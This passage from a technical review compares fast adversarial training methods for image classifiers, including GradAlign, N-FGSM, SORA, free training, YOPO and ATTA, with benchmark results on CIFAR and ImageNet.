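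Larger networks can still be harder to stabilise. When de Jorge and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10, their default noise was no longer enough at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so they doubled it. Settings that work on one dataset can also fail on another. On PathMNIST at 8/255, *SORA* reports 1.90% AutoAttack accuracy for N-FGSM with the published settings, which work well on CIFAR-10.

### Detecting it during training

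The failure doesn't show up in training loss or clean accuracy, and accuracy under the training attack even rises. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy under that attack suddenly dropped. This check adds less than 1% to the roughly 780 passes per epoch that single-step training takes on CIFAR-10.

The attack used to check for collapse must be strong enough to detect it. Pan tracked a collapse in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% by the end of the collapse, so a check with that attack alone would have suggested an improvement. Those three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the budget. Even PGD-10 can miss a collapse, as in one of Pan's runs, where PGD-10 accuracy stayed high on validation images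 while robustness on test images collapsed.

Comparing attack directions gives an earlier warning. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the single-step direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Measuring this similarity requires running PGD, so frequent checks take a lot of computation.

*SORA* introduces PertAlign, a measure that takes less computation. It is the cosine similarity between the gradient with respect to the pixels at the attack's starting point and the same gradient at the attacked image. The attack already computes the first gradient. The backward pass for the weight update goes almost to the input, so continuing it through the first layer gives the second gradient without an extra pass. In the one-pixel example above, the gradient is +0.8 at the start and −0.8 at the end, so PertAlign is −1. In a CIFAR-10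 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

### Remedies and their cost

Gradient alignment is the most direct remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\ \nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)$$

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is small when the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, which is what a single step needs. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Combining it with PGD-2 also prevented the collapse of two-step training at 16/255.

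GradAlign's penalty is slow to compute because it contains a gradient, so the weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown over FGSM, equivalent to about six passes per update, while PGD-2 needs three. At 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 48.14% robust accuracy for GradAlign, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 48.43% for PGD-2 under the same kind of test. GradAlign therefore offers little over PGD-2 at this budget, and its advantage is at larger budgets, where PGD-2 collapses.

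N-FGSM needs only two passes and, in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, matched or beat GradAlign, but longer steps need more noise. At 8/255 with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They report that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halves the training time and performs better, and that noise on the image alone can replace the alignment penalty.

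Other methods choose a separate step size for each image. According to *SORA*, Huang and colleagues (2022) based it on the size of the image's gradient, while Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient's direction. Both quantities can come from the gradient that the attack already computes, so choosing the step size need not add a pass.

SORA, the 2026 method, sets one maximum step size for a whole batch. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The ratio

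$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

gives the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, as a fraction of the slope at the start. If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

In the one-pixel example, α = 8 and r = −1, so α* = 4, which is exactly the peak. In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the step size stays at the 16/255 cap whenever r is above about 0.68, and it is about 5/255 when r is 0. SORA adds no extra pass because r is a running average over earlier batches. Once α* is set, SORA draws a separate step size for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*.

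On CIFAR-10, the rule chose the maximum step size almost throughout training, apparently because the loss was smooth enough that the step rarely needed correcting. On PathMNIST, the rule adjusted the step constantly, and SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 0.42% for FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 18.56% for SORA and 15.52% for N-FGSM. The comparison uses the competing methods' published settings, which favours SORA on unfamiliar data, although the group also searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Removing the random sampling lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST by only 0.2 points, far less than removing the step-size rule, so the sampling seems to matter little.

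Pan's remedy repairs the weights after a collapse begins. Many recipes already keep a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden drift. When PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value, Pan resets the weights to this average. A small delay can make the reset fail. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The reset adds almost no computation, but the training method around it uses three forward computations per update and took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM because the average drifts there too.

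### The remaining gap to PGD

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods under one recipe, with ε = 8/255, 100 epochs and no extra data. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for some of them and for Pan's later method. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time relative to PGD |
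|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 100% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 28% |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 27% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 28% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 80% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 42% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 37% |
| Pan's method with weight resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | about 50% |

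On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods in the benchmark, NuAT and LIET, trail PGD by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The gap is probably real, since each average comes from three runs with standard deviations below 0.2 points. N-FGSM, which is simpler and faster, trails by 2.7 points. LIET stays close to PGD on all three data sets, but NuAT fails badly on the two harder ones. GradAlign takes 80% as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

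Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Part of that claim rests on a PGD run without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10. The single-step methods all use averaging, so they should be compared with PGD that uses it too. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps the PGD attack takes. They also keep the weights with the best validation accuracy, so plain FGSM's 37.28% comes from the network before any collapse. As a result, their table understates how unreliable some of the methods are.

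Pan's own method comes within 0.04 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 and 0.70 points on the other two data sets. The lead could shrink in independent tests, because each data set had only three or four runs and its own tuned penalty weights. Pan is also an author of both LIET and the benchmark. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four did with them, but Pan notes that four successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

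The evidence that one or two steps can match multi-step training is much weaker at larger budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM and GradAlign also fall further behind PGD-10 as the budget grows, and Pan and Yao tested only 8/255. However, PGD-10 needs 5.5 times as many passes as N-FGSM.

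## How does "free" adversarial training get its attack from the weight update?

One forward and backward pass can compute both the weight gradient and the pixel gradient, but PGD training uses only the pixel gradient in an attack step and only the weight gradient in an update. Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses both gradients from each pass to update the perturbation and the weights, so it needs no more passes than standard training.

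### The algorithm line by line

The method adds one setting, the minibatch replay m, which is the number of times in a row that the network trains on the same batch. In place of T epochs of standard training, it does the following:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero, once, at the start of the whole run.
2. Go through the data T/m times instead of T times.
3. For each batch of images x, carry out lines 4 to 6 m times before moving to the next batch.
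4. Run x + δ forward, compute the loss, and run backward once, keeping both the weight gradient and the pixel gradient.
5. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
6. Move every entry of δ by ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.

Replay lets the network train on the same images again after each attack step in line 6. Without it, the step would come too late, because the network would already have moved to the next batch. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes unchanged.

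The algorithm never resets δ, so each batch starts from the perturbation made for the previous one. That perturbation has little to do with the new images, and Wong and colleagues suspected that starting from it helps simply because it is not zero. This led them to try single-step training from a random start.

Suppose ε = 8, in units of 1/255, and the previous batch left one pixel's perturbation at −8, while the new image's gradient at that pixel is positive at every replay. The network first trains on the image with this pixel's perturbation at −8, then at 0, and from the third replay onwards at +8. With m = 8 replays, six of the eight weight updates use the worst perturbation for this pixel, while with m = 2 neither update does.

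Because δ starts at zero and each step has size ε, every entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or +ε. "Free" training still produces robust networks, which is further evidence that the perturbations do not need to vary in size.

### Counting passes

The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10 gave each method 205 epochs. In batches of 128, this comes to about 80,000 weight updates.

| | Standard training | PGD-7 | "Free" training, m = 8 |
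|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per visit to a batch | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight updates per visit | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Visits to each image | 205 | 205 | about 26 |
| Total weight updates | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Total passes | 80,000 | 640,000 | 80,000 |

Both methods take eight passes on each visit to a batch, but PGD-7 updates the weights only once in that time, while "free" training updates them eight times. When Wong and colleagues reran the published code for both methods on their own hardware, an epoch took 1,456 seconds with PGD-7 and 198 seconds with "free" training, a ratio of 7.4.

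### What the method gives up

Each attack step uses a gradient computed before the weight update, but the network trains on the resulting perturbation afterward. The update has just lowered the loss on the previous perturbation, so the step targets a weakness that training has already begun to fix. One update at a normal learning rate changes the weights only slightly, so this delay probably has little effect.

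The images also receive fewer than m attack steps of their own before each update. The number of steps rises from zero at the first replay, when the images carry a perturbation made for other images, to m − 1 at the last. The average is (m − 1)/2, or 3.5 steps for m = 8, whereas PGD-7 takes seven steps before every update.

Free training's largest sacrifice is the number of separate visits to each image. Shafahi and colleagues worried that a network might forget a class whose most informative images came early in an epoch, because it would not see them again for a long time. They therefore tested replay without an attack on a WRN-32-10. Clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and sharply for large m. Even at m = 16, however, it was higher than with PGD-7 training, which reached 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100.

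### Results on CIFAR

Shafahi and colleagues then added the attack and compared both methods on the same network, with ε = 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD-20, and training time in minutes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
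| "Free", m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| "Free", m = 6 | – | – | – | 64.87% | 23.68% | 791 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.94% | 17.08% | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

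On CIFAR-10, "free" training with m = 8 gave robust accuracy a point higher than PGD-7 training and took about a seventh of the time. Under a 100-step attack using the margin loss, however, the two networks scored 46.60% and 46.52%, so they are best regarded as equally robust. Over five runs with m = 8, robust accuracy under PGD-20 with 20 restarts varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points.

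The group also looked for gradient masking. In plots of the loss around test images, the surfaces were as smooth as those of the PGD-7 network, and the loss rose fastest in the direction of the attack. Extending the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

On CIFAR-100, "free" training with m = 8 was 3.1 points more robust than PGD-7 and also had higher clean accuracy. It was 8.8 points more robust than PGD-2, but that baseline may have been weak. The experiments adopted Mądry and colleagues' training code, which took steps of 2/255. If the PGD-2 baseline kept that step size, its two steps could move a pixel by only half the budget. The PGD-2 network's high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy fit that explanation.

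PGD-7 may have trained for too long. It visited each image 205 times, and long adversarial training runs can overfit, so that robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. "Free" training visited each image only 26 times, so it had less opportunity to overfit.

### Results on ImageNet

Before 2019, robust training on ImageNet required large clusters. Shafahi and colleagues cite projects that used 53 and 128 GPUs, whereas they used free adversarial training to train a ResNet-50 on four GPUs in about two days. At ε = 2/255, robustness peaked when each minibatch was replayed four times (m = 4).

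| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Correctly classified images that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.04% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| "Free", m = 2 | 71.21% | 36.34% | 51% |
| "Free", m = 4 | 64.45% | 43.39% | 67% |
| "Free", m = 6 | 60.64% | 41.90% | 69% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 58.12% | 40.01% | 69% |

The last column is the ratio of the two accuracies. It barely changes from m = 4 upwards, so the later decline in robust accuracy comes almost entirely from the decline in clean accuracy. More replays reduce the number of visits to each image without making the network harder to attack. ImageNet runs also visit each image fewer times. The m = 4 run that Wong and colleagues repeated takes 92 epochs' worth of passes, or 23 visits to each image, and m = 8 would leave about 12 for the same computation. The group found m = 4 best at every budget from 2/255 to 7/255.

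At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 was more accurate than one given "free" training with m = 4, but took 3.46 times as long to train (10,435 minutes, just over a week, against 3,016 minutes). It had 64.13% clean accuracy and 36.32% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 60.21% and 31.82% for "free" training. The PGD-2 attack used steps of 2/255, which from a random start can reach the edge of the perturbation budget only half the time, so better tuning might have widened the accuracy gap.

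Some of the time saved by "free" training can be used to train a larger network. A ResNet-152 trained this way reached 35.99% accuracy under PGD-100, within 0.4 points of a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2. It took about 2.4 times as long to train as a ResNet-50 with "free" training, but still around 30% less time than the PGD-2 ResNet-50. The saving applies only to training, since the larger network also needs more computation at inference.

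### The re-test with short schedules

The 2019 experiments compared "free" training with PGD runs of 205 epochs, which turned out to be far longer than necessary. Wong and colleagues shortened training for every method with two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly. They used a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, and mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. On CIFAR-10, they used the same network and test attack as in their single-step experiments.

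| Training method | Visits to each image | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 30 | 60 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 12 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 320 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

PGD-7 was now 4.5 points more robust than "free" training and 4.1 points more accurate on clean images, and it took 3.3 times as long instead of seven times as long. "Free" training took longer than single-step training from a random start, was no more robust, and had lower clean accuracy.

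The group also searched for the shortest run with which each method reached 45% robust accuracy:

| Training method | Visits to each image | Passes per image | Weight updates | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 30 | 5,865 | 6.3 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 10 | 80 | 31,280 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 3,910 | 17.5 |

"Free" training and PGD-7 needed the same number of visits and passes to reach the target. "Free" training made eight times as many weight updates, but the extra updates did not get it there sooner. The number of passes is an accurate measure of training time in these runs, since one pass over the whole training set took between 12.7 and 13.1 seconds under every method.

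Wong and colleagues attribute the tie to the learning rate schedule, which helps "free" training less than the other methods. A cyclic schedule saves epochs by using a high maximum learning rate, and they set each method's maximum as high as it could go before the training loss diverged. That maximum was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD-7 but 0.04 for "free" training.

They do not explain the lower limit, but replay is a likely reason. Eight updates in a row on the same images tend to push the weights in similar directions, so together they act roughly like one update up to eight times as large. Eight updates at 0.04 sum to 0.32, which is of the same order as one update at 0.2. If this is right, the learning rate for "free" training has to fall roughly as m rises, and replay then achieves little more per visit than a single update at a high rate. Replay also leaves very few visits to each image in a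 short run. In the 30 passes per image that FGSM used to reach 45%, "free" training with m = 8 could visit each image fewer than four times.

The comparison was closer on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM for 15 epochs, starting with small images and moving to larger ones, and reran "free" training at its original length.

| Training method | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
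|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

Part of the difference in hours comes from mixed precision, which only the FGSM runs used. With mixed precision, "free" training would have taken 38.8 hours, about three times as long as FGSM training. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points higher than FGSM's, and its robustness was equal or slightly better.

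When Wong and colleagues gave "free" training with m = 3 the same short schedule and computation as FGSM, its robust accuracy at 4/255 dropped to between 27.1% and 27.8%. With half that computation, it was about 22%. They did not tune the schedule for "free" training and caution that more epochs might restore its performance.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, "free" training reached 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 21.76% on CIFAR-100 and 13.51% on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD with weight averaging scored 5.1 to 6.3 points higher, and N-FGSM, which took almost the same time as "free" training, scored 3.1 to 5.3 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, "free" training also scored below plain FGSM, and its clean accuracy of 36.06% was more than 11 points below that of N-FGSM.

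Free adversarial training's one clear advantage in the benchmark was consistency. Across three CIFAR-10 runs, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with 5.33 for random-start FGSM. An average of 3.5 attack steps per update may be enough to prevent the collapses that affect single-step training.

### Does simultaneous training generalise better?

Adversarially trained networks usually do much better on training images than on test images, and this generalisation gap is wider than in standard training. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) uses algorithmic stability theory to study whether "free" training narrows the gap.

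Suppose someone trains a network twice, on data sets S and S′ that differ in a single image. The training method is uniformly stable with constant κ if, on any image z, the expected loss of the two networks differs by at most κ:

$$\sup_{z}\big|\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_S,z)-f(\theta_{S'},z)]\big|\le\kappa$$

The expected gap between training loss and test loss is then also at most κ, because a network that depends little on any one training image cannot have memorised much about it. For adversarial training, f is the worst-case loss within the budget.

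How training alternates between attack and update affects κ. Two runs whose training sets differ by one image soon have slightly different weights. A full attack restarts for every update and can find quite different perturbations for the two sets of weights, which then push the weights further apart. When weights and perturbation are updated together, each update allows only one attack step, which leaves less room for the difference to grow. Farnia and Ozdaglar had already applied stability theory to min-max problems in general in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), whose title sums up the same idea. According to *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), their analysis needed the same strong-concavity assumption as the convergence bound of Wang, Ma and colleagues. The 2024 paper also derives bounds for ordinary adversarial training, which grow with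 the perturbation budget.

Cheng and colleagues measured a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy for "free" training than for ordinary adversarial training over a similar number of iterations. A smaller gap does not mean better test results. For example, a network with 55% robust accuracy on training images and 46% on test images has a gap of 9 points, but one with 80% and 50% resists more attacks on new images despite its 30-point gap. PGD training had the higher robust accuracy on test images in the controlled tests by Wong and colleagues and by Pan and Yao. The smaller gap is more useful for explaining why "free" training could match a PGD-7 run of 205 epochs.

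### Recycled gradients in Fast AdvProp

Reusing gradients can destabilise training in ways that the original method avoids. AdvProp (2020) trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind, to improve accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs, not to resist attacks. With a five-step attack, it takes seven passes per image: five for the attack, one for the adversarial image and one for the clean image.

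*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cut this to 1.2 passes by attacking only 20% of the images, with a single step, and shortened training from 105 to 87 epochs so that the total matched standard training. For each attacked image, one pass on the image with random noise gives both the pixel gradient for the attack and a weight gradient. A pass on the adversarial image then gives a second weight gradient. The method adds the two weight gradients and updates the weights once, so the attack always uses current weights, unlike in "free" training.

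AdvProp originally used a targeted attack, which pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class. Mei and colleagues had to replace it with an untargeted one because a recycled pixel gradient comes from the training loss. Recycling therefore only works when the attack is meant to raise the same loss that the update lowers.

Their first attempts were unstable, and they made four changes:

- **Matching statistics.** Batch normalisation can use the statistics of the current batch or running averages from earlier ones. Attacks normally use the running averages, while training uses the current batch. When one pass had to serve both purposes, the loss became undefined. Using the current batch throughout fixed this.
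- **Shuffling across GPUs.** Training accuracy then reached 88.0% on adversarial images, against 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. The network was apparently exploiting information that batch normalisation passed between images in the same batch. Moving the adversarial images to different GPUs before the second pass broke this link and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.
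- **Equal weight per image.** An attacked image contributes two weight gradients and a clean one only one, so the group halved the weight of both gradients from attacked images.
- **Equal update speeds.** The normalisation layers for adversarial images received gradients from only 20% of the images, so the group rescaled the gradients to make all layers learn at similar rates.

The last two changes raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.20%, the same as with standard training, to 76.53%. Error on ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise and blur, fell from 58.5 to 56.4. The original AdvProp reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet and an error of 52.0 on ImageNet-C, but needed seven times as much computation. When the group shortened it to 15 epochs to match the computation of standard training, its ImageNet accuracy was only 66.8%. Recycling therefore recovered part of AdvProp's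 benefit without extra computation, but only after considerable changes to the method.

"Free" training computes both gradients in a single pass with one set of statistics, so it avoids the mismatch.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

*SORA* sets its step size from the gradients of earlier batches, using the delay that "free" training introduced. The justification is the same as for "free" training, that weights change little in one update, plus the assumption that batches from the same data set are similar.

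"Free" training takes little compute, so it is still attractive when a project needs many robust networks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used it to train 36 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with m = 4, ε = 2/255 and α = 0.6/255. The paper tested whether adversarial images made against one robust model also fool others. With a budget of 16/255, images made against adversarially trained models lowered the average accuracy of other adversarially trained models to 13.16%, compared with 48.09% for images made against standard models.

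The 36 models are not very robust for their budget. Their accuracy under PGD-20 at 2/255 ranged from 20.17% to 40.84%, below the 43.4% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 in 2019. The new ResNet-50 reached 31.49%, about 12 points lower than the 2019 one.

The smaller step size is one possible cause. If the previous batch left a pixel at −2 and the gradient is now always positive, three steps of 0.6 bring it only to −0.2 by the last of the four weight updates, while steps of 2, the whole budget, would have brought it to +2 by the third. But a weaker attack would normally leave clean accuracy higher, and the new ResNet-50's was also lower, at 60.59% against 64.45%, so the rest of the training recipe must also have played a part. For the convolutional networks, the group decided when to stop training from the loss on clean validation images, which may have ended some runs before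 the networks had learned to resist the attack.

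## Can attack work be carried over between layers, epochs or batches?

Besides "free" training, two other kinds of method save passes by reusing attack work. YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") calculates the compute-heavy part of the pixel gradient once and uses it for several attack steps. Warm-start methods store each image's perturbation and continue from it in the next epoch, so single steps add up to a longer attack.

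### Reusing the gradient above the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, split the network after its first layer. If h is that layer's output for the perturbed image x + δ, the chain rule gives the pixel gradient as

$$\nabla_{\delta}L=J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}\,p,\qquad p=\nabla_{h}L$$

where J₀ holds the derivatives of every entry of h with respect to every pixel value. All the later layers influence the pixel gradient only through p. Computing p takes a full pass, but multiplying by J₀ takes almost no work. The first layer of a WRN-34-10 needs about 440,000 multiplications per image, out of several billion for the whole network.

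YOPO-m-n treats each batch as follows:

1. Run one full pass at the current perturbation and keep both p and the weight gradient.
2. Hold p fixed and update the perturbation n times, recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient.
3. Repeat lines 1 and 2 until the method has made m full passes.
4. Add up the m weight gradients and update the weights once.

YOPO-5-2 therefore updates the perturbation ten times in five passes, while PGD-10 needs eleven passes. (The published pseudocode takes each weight gradient after the n updates instead, which would need m + 1 passes, but Zhang and colleagues count m.)

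They justify holding p fixed with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory about steering a system that evolves in steps. Here the layers are the steps, and the weights and the perturbation are the controls of two opposing players. At the solution, the worst perturbation must maximise p·h, with p taken at that solution, and only the first layer's weights appear in this condition. The theorem assumes smooth layers, which ReLU networks lack. During training, p is also computed at the current perturbation, so it becomes outdated as the perturbation changes. Suppose the loss peaks when one pixel's perturbation is +3, the attack starts at 0 with steps of 2, and the first layer only rescales the pixel. Three updates with p fixed take the perturbation to +6, past the peak, whereas PGD would turn back after reaching +4.

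The first-layer updates add even less when the first layer is linear, as a plain convolution is. J₀ is then constant, so with p fixed all n updates move each pixel in the same direction, and together they equal one step of size nα followed by clipping. Zhang and colleagues trained wide and pre-activation ResNets on CIFAR-10, and both designs normally begin with a plain convolution. If they treated that convolution as the first layer, YOPO-5-3 with a step size of 2/255 made the same attack as five ordinary steps of 6/255. Any advantage over PGD-5 would then come from longer steps and from using every weight gradient, not from additional attack steps.

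The table gives the group's results for a 34-layer WideResNet at ε = 8/255. The passes per image are based on training for 105 epochs with PGD and 40 with YOPO.

| Training method | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 420 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 630 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 1,155 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| "Free", m = 8 | – | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
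| YOPO-3-5 | 120 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 200 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched PGD-10 in less than a fifth of the time and "free" training in about 70% of the time. Most of its speedup over PGD comes from its shorter schedule of 40 epochs. Every PGD and YOPO run took 2.3 to 2.7 minutes per forward-backward pass over the training set, so 40 epochs of PGD-10 would have taken about 1,030 minutes. YOPO-5-3 would then have been 2.2 times as fast, rather than 5.7 times. PGD-10 might have done nearly as well on the shorter schedule, since Wong and colleagues later found 40 epochs enough for PGD-7.

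The runs with the TRADES loss make a fairer comparison, because every method trained for 105 epochs. On a ResNet-18, TRADES-YOPO-3-4 reached 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20 after 259 minutes of training, and ordinary ten-step TRADES reached 44.50% after 633 minutes. Ordinary TRADES took 2.4 times as long, as expected from the number of passes, since it needs twelve and the YOPO variant needs five (three for the attack and two for the update). However, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the published code for this variant did not converge when they ran it.

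Zhang and colleagues point out that "free" training is nearly the same as YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO updates the weights only after the last of the m passes. They warn that building up weight-update momentum across several versions of one batch causes serious overfitting.

### Continuing the attack in the next epoch

When an image comes up again in the next epoch, the network has changed only slightly, so the old perturbation may still work. Zheng and colleagues tested this by saving a network at the end of each of the three epochs before the target epoch and training three others in the same way from different random seeds. Adversarial images made against the earlier versions kept more than 93% of their strength against the target network, measured by either errors or loss, and were more effective than images made against the separately trained networks.

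They then carried perturbations forward from one epoch to the next, adding one step per epoch, and found that old steps raised the loss about as much as new ones. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the loss as much as a fresh PGD-12 attack, and on MNIST, 40 epochs matched PGD-35.

Their training method, ATTA, starts each attack from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch. Random crops and flips complicate this. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each image to 40 × 40 pixels, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and flips it half of the time. If one epoch's window starts at column 3 of the padded image (counting from 0), and the next epoch's starts at column 6 and is flipped, then column 27 of the window shows column 30 of the padded image in the first epoch and column 10 in the second. If perturbations were stored by their position in the window, the one at column 27 would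 land 20 columns from the pixels it was made for.

ATTA stores the perturbation on the padded image instead. In each epoch it applies the same crop and flip to the clean image and the stored perturbation, then attacks the result. It then reverses the crop and flip and saves the new perturbation. Pixels outside the crop window keep their old values. The outermost columns of the original image fall inside only five of the nine possible window positions, so the attack updates their perturbations in just over half of the epochs.

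Reversing the crops and flips made a large difference to one-step ATTA on CIFAR-10:

| Crops and flips | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Used, but not reversed | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Used and reversed | 85.71% | 50.96% |

The high clean accuracy in the middle row suggests that misplaced perturbations act as a weak attack, so training on them reduces accuracy only slightly and adds little robustness.

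### What warm starts save

Zheng and colleagues compared ATTA with other methods on a WRN-34-10 at ε = 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.43% | 48.24% | 335 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 3 steps | 85.44% | 52.56% | 267 |
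| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

One-step ATTA was 15 times as fast as PGD-10, but warm starts explain only part of this. Ten-step ATTA computes as many gradients per update as PGD-10 and still finished 2.9 times as fast, so that factor must come from its 40-epoch schedule. Cutting ATTA from ten steps to one gives the remaining factor of 5.1, but it also lowered robustness by 3.4 points, so the number of steps still mattered with warm starts.

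The robustness figures have a similar problem. Ten-step ATTA beat PGD-10 by 7.3 points, but the group did not run PGD-10 on the short schedule. Long adversarial training often overfits, which may explain part of the gap. With TRADES, the ten-step baseline was stronger and reached 56.60%, while one-step ATTA reached 54.50% in a tenth of the time. All these robustness figures come from PGD-20, not AutoAttack.

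On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, a ResNet-50 trained for 20 epochs with two-step ATTA had 43.57% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 43.39% for "free" training with m = 4. ATTA's clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower, but it used about 60 passes per image, compared with 92 for "free" training.

These savings require extra memory. A padded copy of the CIFAR-10 training set holds 240 million values, or 960 MB at four bytes each. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels, the perturbations would take up roughly 190 GB even at one byte per value and without padding. "Free" training stores the perturbation for only one batch, which takes 1.6 MB for 128 CIFAR-10 images.

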